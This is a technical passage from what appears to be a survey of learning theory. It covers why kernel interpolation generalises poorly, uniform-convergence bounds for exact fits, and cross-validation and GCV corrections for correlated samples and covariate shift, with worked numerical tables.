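People usually choose a kernel of given smoothness for inputs of given dimension, and its eigenvalues then fall like j^(−α) with α > 1. Li, Zhang and Lin prove in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* that, for a large class of such kernels, exact fits to noisy labels predict new data poorly. For any ε > 0, the excess risk of these fits, averaged over the noise, is at least of order σ²n^(−ε) once n is large enough.

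The proof uses the fact that lowering λ can only increase the variance of the predictions. The variance at λ = 0 is therefore at least the variance at any positive λ, and at a positive λ one can compute it. For λ = n^(−α+ε), it is of order

σ²λ^(−1/α)/n = σ²n^(−ε/α).

Earlier proofs covered penalties only down to about n^(−1/2). Li and colleagues extend the range to n^(−α+ε) by assuming that the kernel is Hölder continuous and that its eigenfunctions are not too large at any input. Sobolev kernels on bounded regions and the kernel that describes very wide neural networks on a sphere both meet these conditions. Such networks therefore also generalise poorly in this setting if they are trained until they fit every noisy label.

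Li and colleagues point out that their bound does not strictly prove inconsistency. A lower bound of n^(−ε) for every ε > 0 allows an excess risk that falls to zero like 1/ln n. The sample size at which the bound begins to hold also depends on ε, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for a particular data set. Earlier papers had proved inconsistency in narrower cases, such as the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions.

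Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, drops the continuity condition and measures the error in stronger norms. For an error with coefficients a_j, the squared norm is Σ a_j²/μ_j^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. This is the excess risk at γ = 0 and the squared kernel norm at γ = 1. When the eigenfunctions are bounded, the squared error is at least of order n^(γα−ε), so it grows with n for every γ > 0. For a first-order Sobolev kernel in one dimension, α is 2, and at γ = ½ the squared error grows almost in proportion to n. The interpolant's average error may be tolerable, but its oscillations get worse as n grows. Ridge regression with a well-chosen λ reaches the best possible rate in the same norms, which Yang takes as evidence that λ has to be tuned.

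### High-dimensional inputs

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Liang and Rakhlin, who proved that kernel interpolation can generalise when n is of the same order as the dimension d and the data have a low-dimensional structure. A later paper by Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai covers n = d^l for non-integer l above 1. Both papers let d grow with n, while Li and colleagues hold it fixed, so their results do not conflict.

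In high dimension, the kernel exp(⟨x, x′⟩/d) behaves much like a linear kernel with a spike added. For random inputs on a sphere of radius √d, ⟨x, x⟩/d is 1, so every diagonal entry of K is e. For two different inputs, ⟨x, x′⟩/d is about 1/√d in size, so the kernel is close to 1 + ⟨x, x′⟩/d. The matrix K is therefore close to that of a linear model with an intercept, plus (e − 2)·I. This last term acts like a spike of height 0.718 and comes from the quadratic and higher terms of the exponential.

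In 1,000 dimensions there are 1,000 linear directions with eigenvalues near 0.001 and about 500,000 quadratic ones with eigenvalues near 0.000001. With 30,000 examples of pure noise, the effective-ridge formula gives the interpolant an expected loss of about 1.06σ². With 500,000 examples, it gives 1.38σ², because there are now about as many examples as quadratic directions and the fit follows the noise along them instead of spreading it thinly. The training loss is zero in both cases, even though the model trained on more data is worse.

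### Uniform bounds for exact fits

Uniform bounds over a norm ball can be too loose for interpolants that predict well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct linear classifiers and neural networks that have test error below a small ε after gradient descent. Even when a uniform bound on |R(f) − R_n(f)| covers only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, the resulting upper bound on the error rate is above 1 − ε, which is close to useless.

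The spiked kernel shows how this can happen in regression. Suppose f̂ fits the labels g(x_i) + ε_i exactly and has an expected loss near σ². If the noise is symmetric, a sample with the same inputs and labels g(x_i) − ε_i is just as likely. On that mirrored sample, f̂ misses every label by 2ε_i, so its average loss is about 4σ². Any bound that covers both f̂ and the mirrored sample must allow a difference of about 3σ², even though f̂ is a good predictor. Nagarajan adds in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) that uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

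*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates how large the failure is for kernels built from random features, when the target is linear and n and d grow in proportion. It uses a ball whose squared radius is slightly larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolant (1.5 times in its plots), and compares three quantities. The table shows how each changes with n/d when the number of features is very large.

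| Quantity | Noisy labels | Noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest R(f) − R_n(f) in the ball | grows like (n/d)^(1/2) | falls like (n/d)^(−1/2) |
| Largest expected loss among exact fits in the ball | constant, above σ² | falls like (n/d)^(−1) |
| Expected loss of the minimum-norm interpolant | σ² plus a term like (n/d)^(−1) | falls like (n/d)^(−2) |

With noisy labels, the squared norm needed to fit the data grows in proportion to n, so the ordinary bound gets worse with more data. A bound that covers only exact fits stays finite, but it does not fall to σ².

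Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, recover consistency with that same restriction. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that with high probability every exact fit with norm at most B satisfies

R(f) ≤ (1 + γ)·B²T/n,

where B is at least the norm of the target, T is again the sum of the tail eigenvalues, and γ is small if the tail has high rank and the head has few directions. Storing the noise in the tail takes a squared norm of about nσ²/T. Putting this in for B² gives σ², the lowest loss any predictor can have. The constant in front has to be 1 for this to work, since a factor of 2 would give 2σ² at every sample size. The smooth-loss bound of Srebro and colleagues has nearly the same form, but its constant is far too large.

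The formula may also explain why the middle row of the table stays above σ². When the squared radius is 1.5 times the smallest possible, the bound is 1.5σ², because the ball contains exact fits worse than the minimum-norm one.

In the 600-example problem, the interpolant's squared norm is about 11.5, so B²T/n is 0.57, and the actual expected loss is 0.529. The ordinary norm-ball bound, with the loss capped at 9σ² = 4.5, adds a margin of about 6.5, which is more than the cap. A ball of that radius contains many functions that predict badly, but almost all of them also fit the training data badly, so they are excluded when we consider only functions with near-zero training loss.

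Koehler and colleagues also answer an impossibility result by Bartlett and Long, who showed that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the fitted predictor and the sample size. That result does not rule out the bound for exact fits, which also requires the training loss to be zero.

*Optimistic Rates* extends the result to any training loss. Its bound is (√R_n(f) + C)², where C is essentially ‖f‖√(T/n) when the tail is flat. When R_n(f) is zero, this reduces to the bound for exact fits. The bound also shows why the penalty hardly matters when overfitting is benign. As λ falls, the fit follows more of the noise, so √R_n(f) falls from σ to 0 while ‖f‖√(T/n) rises from near 0 to σ, and their sum stays close to σ. *Optimistic Rates* proves that the expected loss approaches σ² simultaneously for all norm limits at or above the norm of the target.

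### Beyond Gaussian inputs

The proofs of both bounds assume Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues note that the noise need only be sub-Gaussian. They saw no reason why a similar bound shouldn't hold much more widely, but Zhou and colleagues later found a case in which it fails. They multiply Gaussian tail features by a factor that depends on the head features, so the tail is larger for some inputs than for others. With Gaussian features of the same covariance, the tail would be almost the same size for every input. The Gaussian formula is too optimistic in their example.

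Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, replace Gaussian inputs with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. They study linear regression with interpolants that minimise Σ|w_j|^p for p > 1, or other norms. Their proof uses the same idea as the flat-tail argument above, that the smallest norm needed to fit residuals z with many small coordinates is nearly proportional to ‖z‖. For p = 2, with |N| equal tail eigenvalues, their conditions reduce to those of Bartlett and colleagues, which require a tail sum well below n and |N| well above n.

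The case p = 1 depends on the distribution. Koehler and colleagues proved consistency for some Gaussian problems, but Barzilai and Shamir show that with inputs of random sign, the excess risk can grow at least like σ² ln n.

Barzilai and Shamir bound the loss of the minimum-norm solution, not of every exact fit with a small norm. They also still assume independent coordinates, which the eigenfunctions of a kernel rarely satisfy. For example, sine waves of different frequencies are dependent because they are all functions of the same x. The GCV theorem of Misiakiewicz and Saeed allows dependent eigenfunctions and covers λ = 0, but only for kernels whose tail has a large enough sum.

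### From zero to the best penalty

The next table gives the expected loss as λ rises from zero, calculated with the effective-ridge formula. The flat-tail columns are for the 600-example problem with noise variance 0.5.

| λ | Training loss, flat tail | Expected loss, flat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.522 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.515 |
| 0.2 | 0.347 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.763 |

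The best penalty is near 0.05 and improves on the interpolant by only 0.014, while the training loss rises from 0 to 0.132 between no penalty and the best one. In this problem, too large a penalty does far more damage than too small a one. In a simulation of the same problem, *Optimistic Rates* found a roughly flat loss at all small penalties, and its bound stayed close to the measured loss.

*Optimistic Rates* also shows that a tuned ridge penalty works under weaker conditions than interpolation. The ridge fit needs a head with few directions and a small T‖g‖²/n but, unlike interpolation, doesn't need a tail of high rank. If the tail has only about as many directions as there are examples, the interpolant can be very poor while a tuned ridge fit is nearly optimal.

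For a kernel with eigenvalues 1/j², small penalties are harmful. This table is for 10,000 examples of pure noise with σ = 1.

| λ | Training loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 | 0.995 | 1.002 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.977 | 1.008 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.788 | 1.078 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.090 | 1.618 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.000 |

A penalty of λ = 0.0018 was best for a target of norm 1 at this sample size. Reducing λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ raises the excess risk tenfold, because the variance is proportional to λ^(−1/2). The variance levels off only once λ is near 10⁻⁸, the size of the 10,000th eigenvalue.

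Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, identify the nth eigenvalue as the general threshold for the penalty λ. For eigenvalues j^(−α) and λ = n^(−b), they bound the variance by a multiple of σ²n^(b/α − 1) when b is at most α. At the threshold, b = α, the bound no longer shrinks with n. Above the threshold, the bound is the same for real kernels as for independent features. In tests with the kernel min(x, x′) on [0, 1] and between 100 and 1,000 examples, replacing its sine-wave features with independent Gaussian or random-sign features left the learning curves unchanged.

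Below the threshold, the eigenvalues no longer determine the expected loss. Independent features give a variance of order σ², as in the last row of the table. For real kernels, Cheng and colleagues can only prove an upper bound of order σ²n^(2(α−1)), up to logarithms, which grows with n. In their experiments without a penalty, the variance stayed constant for the Laplace kernel but kept growing for the kernel of a neural network with one hidden layer. The expected loss of 2.000 at λ = 0 is therefore a prediction for independent features, and a real kernel with the same eigenvalues could have a much higher loss.

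## Dependent samples and shifted inputs

Several earlier results, including the leave-one-out shortcut and the limit on the fitted norm, are algebraic and hold for any data. The results that connect training loss to expected loss also require that the examples are independent and that new examples come from the same distribution.

### Where the two assumptions enter

The symmetrisation and stability proofs both depend on swapping a training example with a fresh one without changing any probabilities. If two training examples are correlated, replacing one with a fresh example removes the correlation and so changes the probabilities. The swap changes them too if new inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. McDiarmid's inequality also requires the training examples to be independent.

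The correction 2σ²·df(λ)/n assumes uncorrelated noise. If the noise terms have correlation matrix C, Efron's covariance formula instead gives a gap of 2σ²·tr(SC)/n for independent fresh labels at the training inputs.

Uniform bounds still hold for dependent samples, but with a smaller effective sample size. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a method that Yu introduced in 1994, which cuts a sequence into nearly independent blocks and counts blocks instead of examples. *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry* (2026) studies kernel ridge regression on a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one. The excess risk falls with the same power of n as for independent data, but the theorem requires a sample size that grows in proportion to the time the chain takes to become nearly independent of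 its starting state.

### A duplicated example

In the two-point example, suppose both training inputs are 0, as when a sensor takes two readings a moment apart. Each label is 1 plus noise of +1 or −1, and the two noise terms have correlation r. With nλ = ½, the fit at 0 is 80% of the mean label, and leave-one-out predicts each label as two thirds of the other. GCV equals leave-one-out here because the diagonal of S is constant. The values in the table are averages over the noise.

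| Noise correlation r | Leave-one-out and GCV | Loss on an independent fresh label at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.68 |

As r rises, each label carries more information about the noise in the other, so the model appears to predict noise. The actual loss rises because the two noise terms average out less.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) show in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that when new labels are independent of the sample, the leave-one-out estimate is too low by twice the average covariance between each label and its leave-one-out prediction. Here that is 2 × ⅔ × r, and adding it back gives 1.56 at every r, which is the loss of a fit to one example. The correction requires knowing the covariances of the labels. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends it to other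 models and losses, partly by simulating data from a fitted model, which can take too much computation.

Correlation does not always bias leave-one-out. If the new label is a third reading with the same correlation r to the others, the model can predict part of its noise, and leave-one-out is unbiased for a fit with one fewer example. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that, in general, the omitted example must relate to the remaining ones as a new example relates to the training sample for leave-one-out to be unbiased. Predicting new observations in clusters already in the data meets this condition, but predicting for new clusters does not.

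### Correcting GCV for correlated samples

Suppose a data set of 100 examples contains 50 distinct ones, each recorded twice. Duplicating every example does not change any function's average loss, so the fit, the training loss and df(λ) are the same as for the 50. If df(λ) is 20, GCV divides the training loss by (1 − 20/100)² = 0.64 when it should divide by (1 − 20/50)² = 0.36, so its estimate is 44% too low.

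Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, derive a correction for partial correlation, which they call CorrGCV. It multiplies the training loss by the ratio of the effective ridge to λ, and then by a second factor that depends on the eigenvalues c_j of the correlation matrix C. The calculation reduces to three steps, with u = df(λ)/n:

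1. Find the number t for which the average of c_j/(c_j + t) equals u.
2. Average the squares of those fractions, and call the result v.
3. Divide the training loss by t(u − v).

With uncorrelated samples every c_j is 1 and the divisor is (1 − u)², as in ordinary GCV. With exact duplicates it is 0.36.

The next table gives the factor that multiplies the training loss in a long time series whose correlations decay as exp(−lag/ξ), with u = 0.2. Altman's earlier correction accounts for correlated noise but not for correlated inputs.

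| Correlation length ξ | Ordinary GCV | CorrGCV | Altman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 1.56 | 87 | 1,740 |

The formulas imply that ordinary GCV never exceeds CorrGCV and that Altman's correction never falls below it.

Atanasov and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated Gaussian data. The estimators agreed at ξ = 0.01, but at ξ = 100 only CorrGCV matched the measured loss, and only CorrGCV located the best penalty. With power-law correlations that decayed as lag^(−0.3), the loss fell with sample size at the same rate as for independent data. The other two estimators reproduced that rate but not the level of the loss.

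CorrGCV requires the noise to have the same correlations as the inputs. Otherwise the training loss is not proportional to the expected loss, so no multiplier can convert one into the other unless the noise variance is known. The same problem arises when the input distribution shifts.

The theory also covers linear ridge regression on Gaussian features that all share one correlation matrix across samples. Kernel eigenfunctions of a slowly drifting input break this condition, because an eigenfunction that oscillates ten times over the input range loses correlation sooner than one that oscillates once. For a kernel model, CorrGCV is therefore an approximation and needs checking against later data.

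The user must estimate C from the data. For a stationary series, the correlations depend only on the lag, so the user needs one number per lag or a fitted curve such as the exponential.

A test set taken just after the training period can also understate the long-run loss. Atanasov and colleagues find that its loss is about 1 − ρ times the long-run loss, where ρ is the share of a new input's variance that the training inputs predict. For exponential correlations with correlation length ξ, ρ is exp(−2·lag/ξ). With ξ = 100, the loss five steps after training is therefore about 10% of the long-run loss. With a gap of 1.5 correlation lengths, the test loss is only about 5% too low.

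### Rotationally invariant data

Luo, Li and Sur (2024), in *ROTI-GCV*, instead study dependent inputs with independent noise. They assume that rotating the features leaves the distribution of the data matrix unchanged. This allows autocorrelated rows, rows that are all equally correlated, and t-distributed rows with as few as three degrees of freedom. They prove that ordinary GCV is generally biased for such data.

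Instead of rescaling the training loss, their method uses it to estimate the signal strength and the noise variance. In their model, the training loss at any λ is close to a known combination of these two unknowns, so fits at several penalties give several equations, which they solve by least squares. A formula then turns the two estimates into the expected loss at each λ.

Rotational invariance implies that the target has no preferred direction among the features. In real data the target often lies along the directions of largest variance, which breaks this assumption. Luo and colleagues adapt the method by treating a chosen set of those directions separately.

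### Groups of related examples

Many data sets contain several noisy versions of each underlying object. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Regression in Structured Non-IID Settings*, bound the excess risk of kernel ridge regression on p independent groups of m examples each. The variance term is proportional to

r/p + (1 − r)/(pm),

where r, between 0 and 1, now measures how alike two members of a group are. The bound assumes sub-Gaussian noise and ignores factors that grow more slowly than any power of p.

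The effective number of examples is therefore pm/(1 + (m − 1)r), which lies between the number of groups and the total number of examples. With 100 groups of 10, it is 1,000 at r = 0, 526 at r = 0.1, 182 at r = 0.5 and 100 at r = 1. At r = 0.1, increasing the group size from 10 to 100 raises the effective number only from 526 to 917. General bounds for dependent sequences are much looser here, and become looser as m grows.

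Zhang and colleagues also trained small neural networks to estimate the noise in corrupted data, with 128 examples per training step. One copy per data point worked best at the two lower noise levels, and several copies worked better at the two higher ones. With the number of examples fixed at 128, the bound rises with the number of copies m, so it can explain why extra copies did little harm at high noise but not why they helped.

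The leave-one-out shortcut also works for groups. Let S_GG be the block of S for the members of one group. Multiplying the group's training errors by (I − S_GG)⁻¹ gives the errors on that group from a fit that excludes it, so one fit is enough to compute these errors for every group.

### Weighting the training loss when inputs shift

Covariate shift means that new inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs, while the relation between input and label stays the same. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by w(x), the density of new inputs at x divided by the density of training inputs at x. For a function fixed in advance, the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under the new distribution, if the training distribution covers every region where new inputs fall.

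In the two-point example, suppose 90% of training inputs are 0 and 90% of new inputs are 1. The weights are 1/9 at input 0 and 9 at input 1. The zero function has an expected loss of 1.9 on the training distribution and 1.1 on the new one. The weighted training loss averages 1.1, but with 100 examples it has a standard deviation of 0.26. The average loss on seven labelled examples from the new distribution would be about as precise.

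A common shortcut estimates the number of effective examples by dividing n by the average squared weight. It gives 12 here because it ignores the loss. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) relates this number to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Capping the weights reduces the variance but adds bias. A cap of 4 cuts the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 and moves the average from 1.1 to 0.6. Raising the weights to a power below 1 is another compromise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on unknown features such as the noise level.

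The fit itself can also use weights. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, give the solution as α = (K + nλD)⁻¹y, where D is diagonal with entries 1/w(x_i). Each example gets its own penalty, which is lighter where new inputs are common. The weighted training loss of this fit underestimates the expected loss, as the training loss does without weights. The leave-one-out argument still works with K(K + nλD)⁻¹ in place of S, and the weighted average of the squared leave-one-out errors removes this bias when the examples are independent.

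Whether the fit needs weights depends on the target. If the target lies in the function space, Della Vecchia and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order (W/n)^(2/3) with weights and W·n^(−2/3) without, for α = 2 and s = 1, where W is the largest weight. At W = 9 these differ by about a factor of two, ignoring constants. For the same α and s, unbounded weights slow their rate for the weighted fit to n^(−1/2), though capping the weights may improve it. If the target lies outside the space, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong function.

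Their main result concerns computation. The Nyström method builds the fit from kernel functions centred at m of the n training inputs, which reduces computing time from order n³ to order m³ + m²n. They trained on one person's activity data and tested on another's, using weights estimated from the inputs.

| Data set | n | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted | Error, weighted Nyström | Training time, weighted | Training time, weighted Nyström |
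|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 20,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1,785 s | 89 s |
| WISDM | 25,000 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3,364 s | 9.9 s |

Density ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Kernel mean matching avoids estimating them by weighting the training bumps so that their average matches the average bump at the new inputs. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, extend its guarantees to inputs correlated in time or space, with independent noise. They replace n by an effective sample size that depends on how smoothly the loss varies with the input. By their formula, if neighbouring one-dimensional inputs have correlation 0.9, the losses have correlation 0.90 when the loss varies on a scale of ten standard deviations of the input, and 0.16 when the scale is a tenth of one. Their confidence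 intervals had close to the stated coverage in simulations and were less overconfident than standard ones on three sets of monitoring data.

### Choosing the penalty without new labels

The best λ can change with the input distribution. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, Wang (2023) drew 250 examples with five sixths of the inputs in the left half of [0, 1], while five sixths of new inputs fell in the right half.

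| λ | Excess risk, training distribution | Excess risk, new distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

Ordinary validation would pick the middle penalty, but the smallest is best for the new inputs. Wang's method needs unlabelled new inputs but not a density ratio. It splits the labelled data in half and fits one candidate model per penalty on the first half. It then fits a single model with a very small penalty, of order 1/n, on the second half. The method uses that model's predictions at the new inputs as pseudo-labels and keeps the candidate whose predictions are closest to them.

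The model that produces the pseudo-labels can predict poorly and still lead to a good choice of candidate. When the method compares candidates, the model's noise largely averages out over many new inputs, but its bias does not, so the model uses a small penalty to keep its bias low. Wang proves that the selection adds an excess risk of order 1/n_eff + 1/n₀, up to logarithms, where n₀ is the number of new inputs. The effective sample size n_eff is the number of labelled examples from the new distribution that would be as informative as the training data, and it is at least n divided by the largest weight.

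The effect of a shift on n_eff depends on its direction. In one of Wang's examples, the variances of the features fall like j^(−4) in the training data and j^(−2) in the new data, and n_eff is of order √n. If the two distributions are swapped, n_eff is of order n, because the training data then cover more than is needed for the new data.

The method can be used to choose λ but not to estimate the expected loss, because the distance to the pseudo-labels includes errors in the pseudo-labels and leaves out the label noise.

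### When the relation itself changes

Della Vecchia et al. and Zaytsev et al. assume that the distribution of labels at each input stays the same. Wang assumes this only of the mean label, because Wang's method compares functions rather than losses. None of these methods can detect when its assumption fails. For example, if the mean label at input 1 rises from 0 to 1 in the new population, the zero function's expected loss there rises from 1.1 to 2.0, while the weighted training loss still averages 1.1.

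### Which estimate to use

| Situation | Estimate | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| New examples relate to the sample as its members relate to each other | Ordinary leave-one-out | That this relation holds |
| New examples come from new groups | Leave out whole groups | Which examples belong together |
| Time series, long-run loss, noise correlated like the inputs | CorrGCV | The correlation at each lag |
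| Time series, long-run loss, other noise | A later test block, after a gap | Roughly how long correlations last |
| Dependent or heavy-tailed inputs, independent noise, no preferred direction | The method of Luo and colleagues | That the target doesn't favour high-variance directions, or which ones it favours |
| Shifted inputs, loss of a given model | Weighted loss on held-out examples | The density ratio, and that the relation is unchanged |
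| Shifted inputs, choice of λ | Pseudo-labels | A sample of new inputs, and that the mean label at each input is unchanged |
| Changed relation between input and label | Loss on labelled new examples | Nothing about the shift, but new labels are essential |
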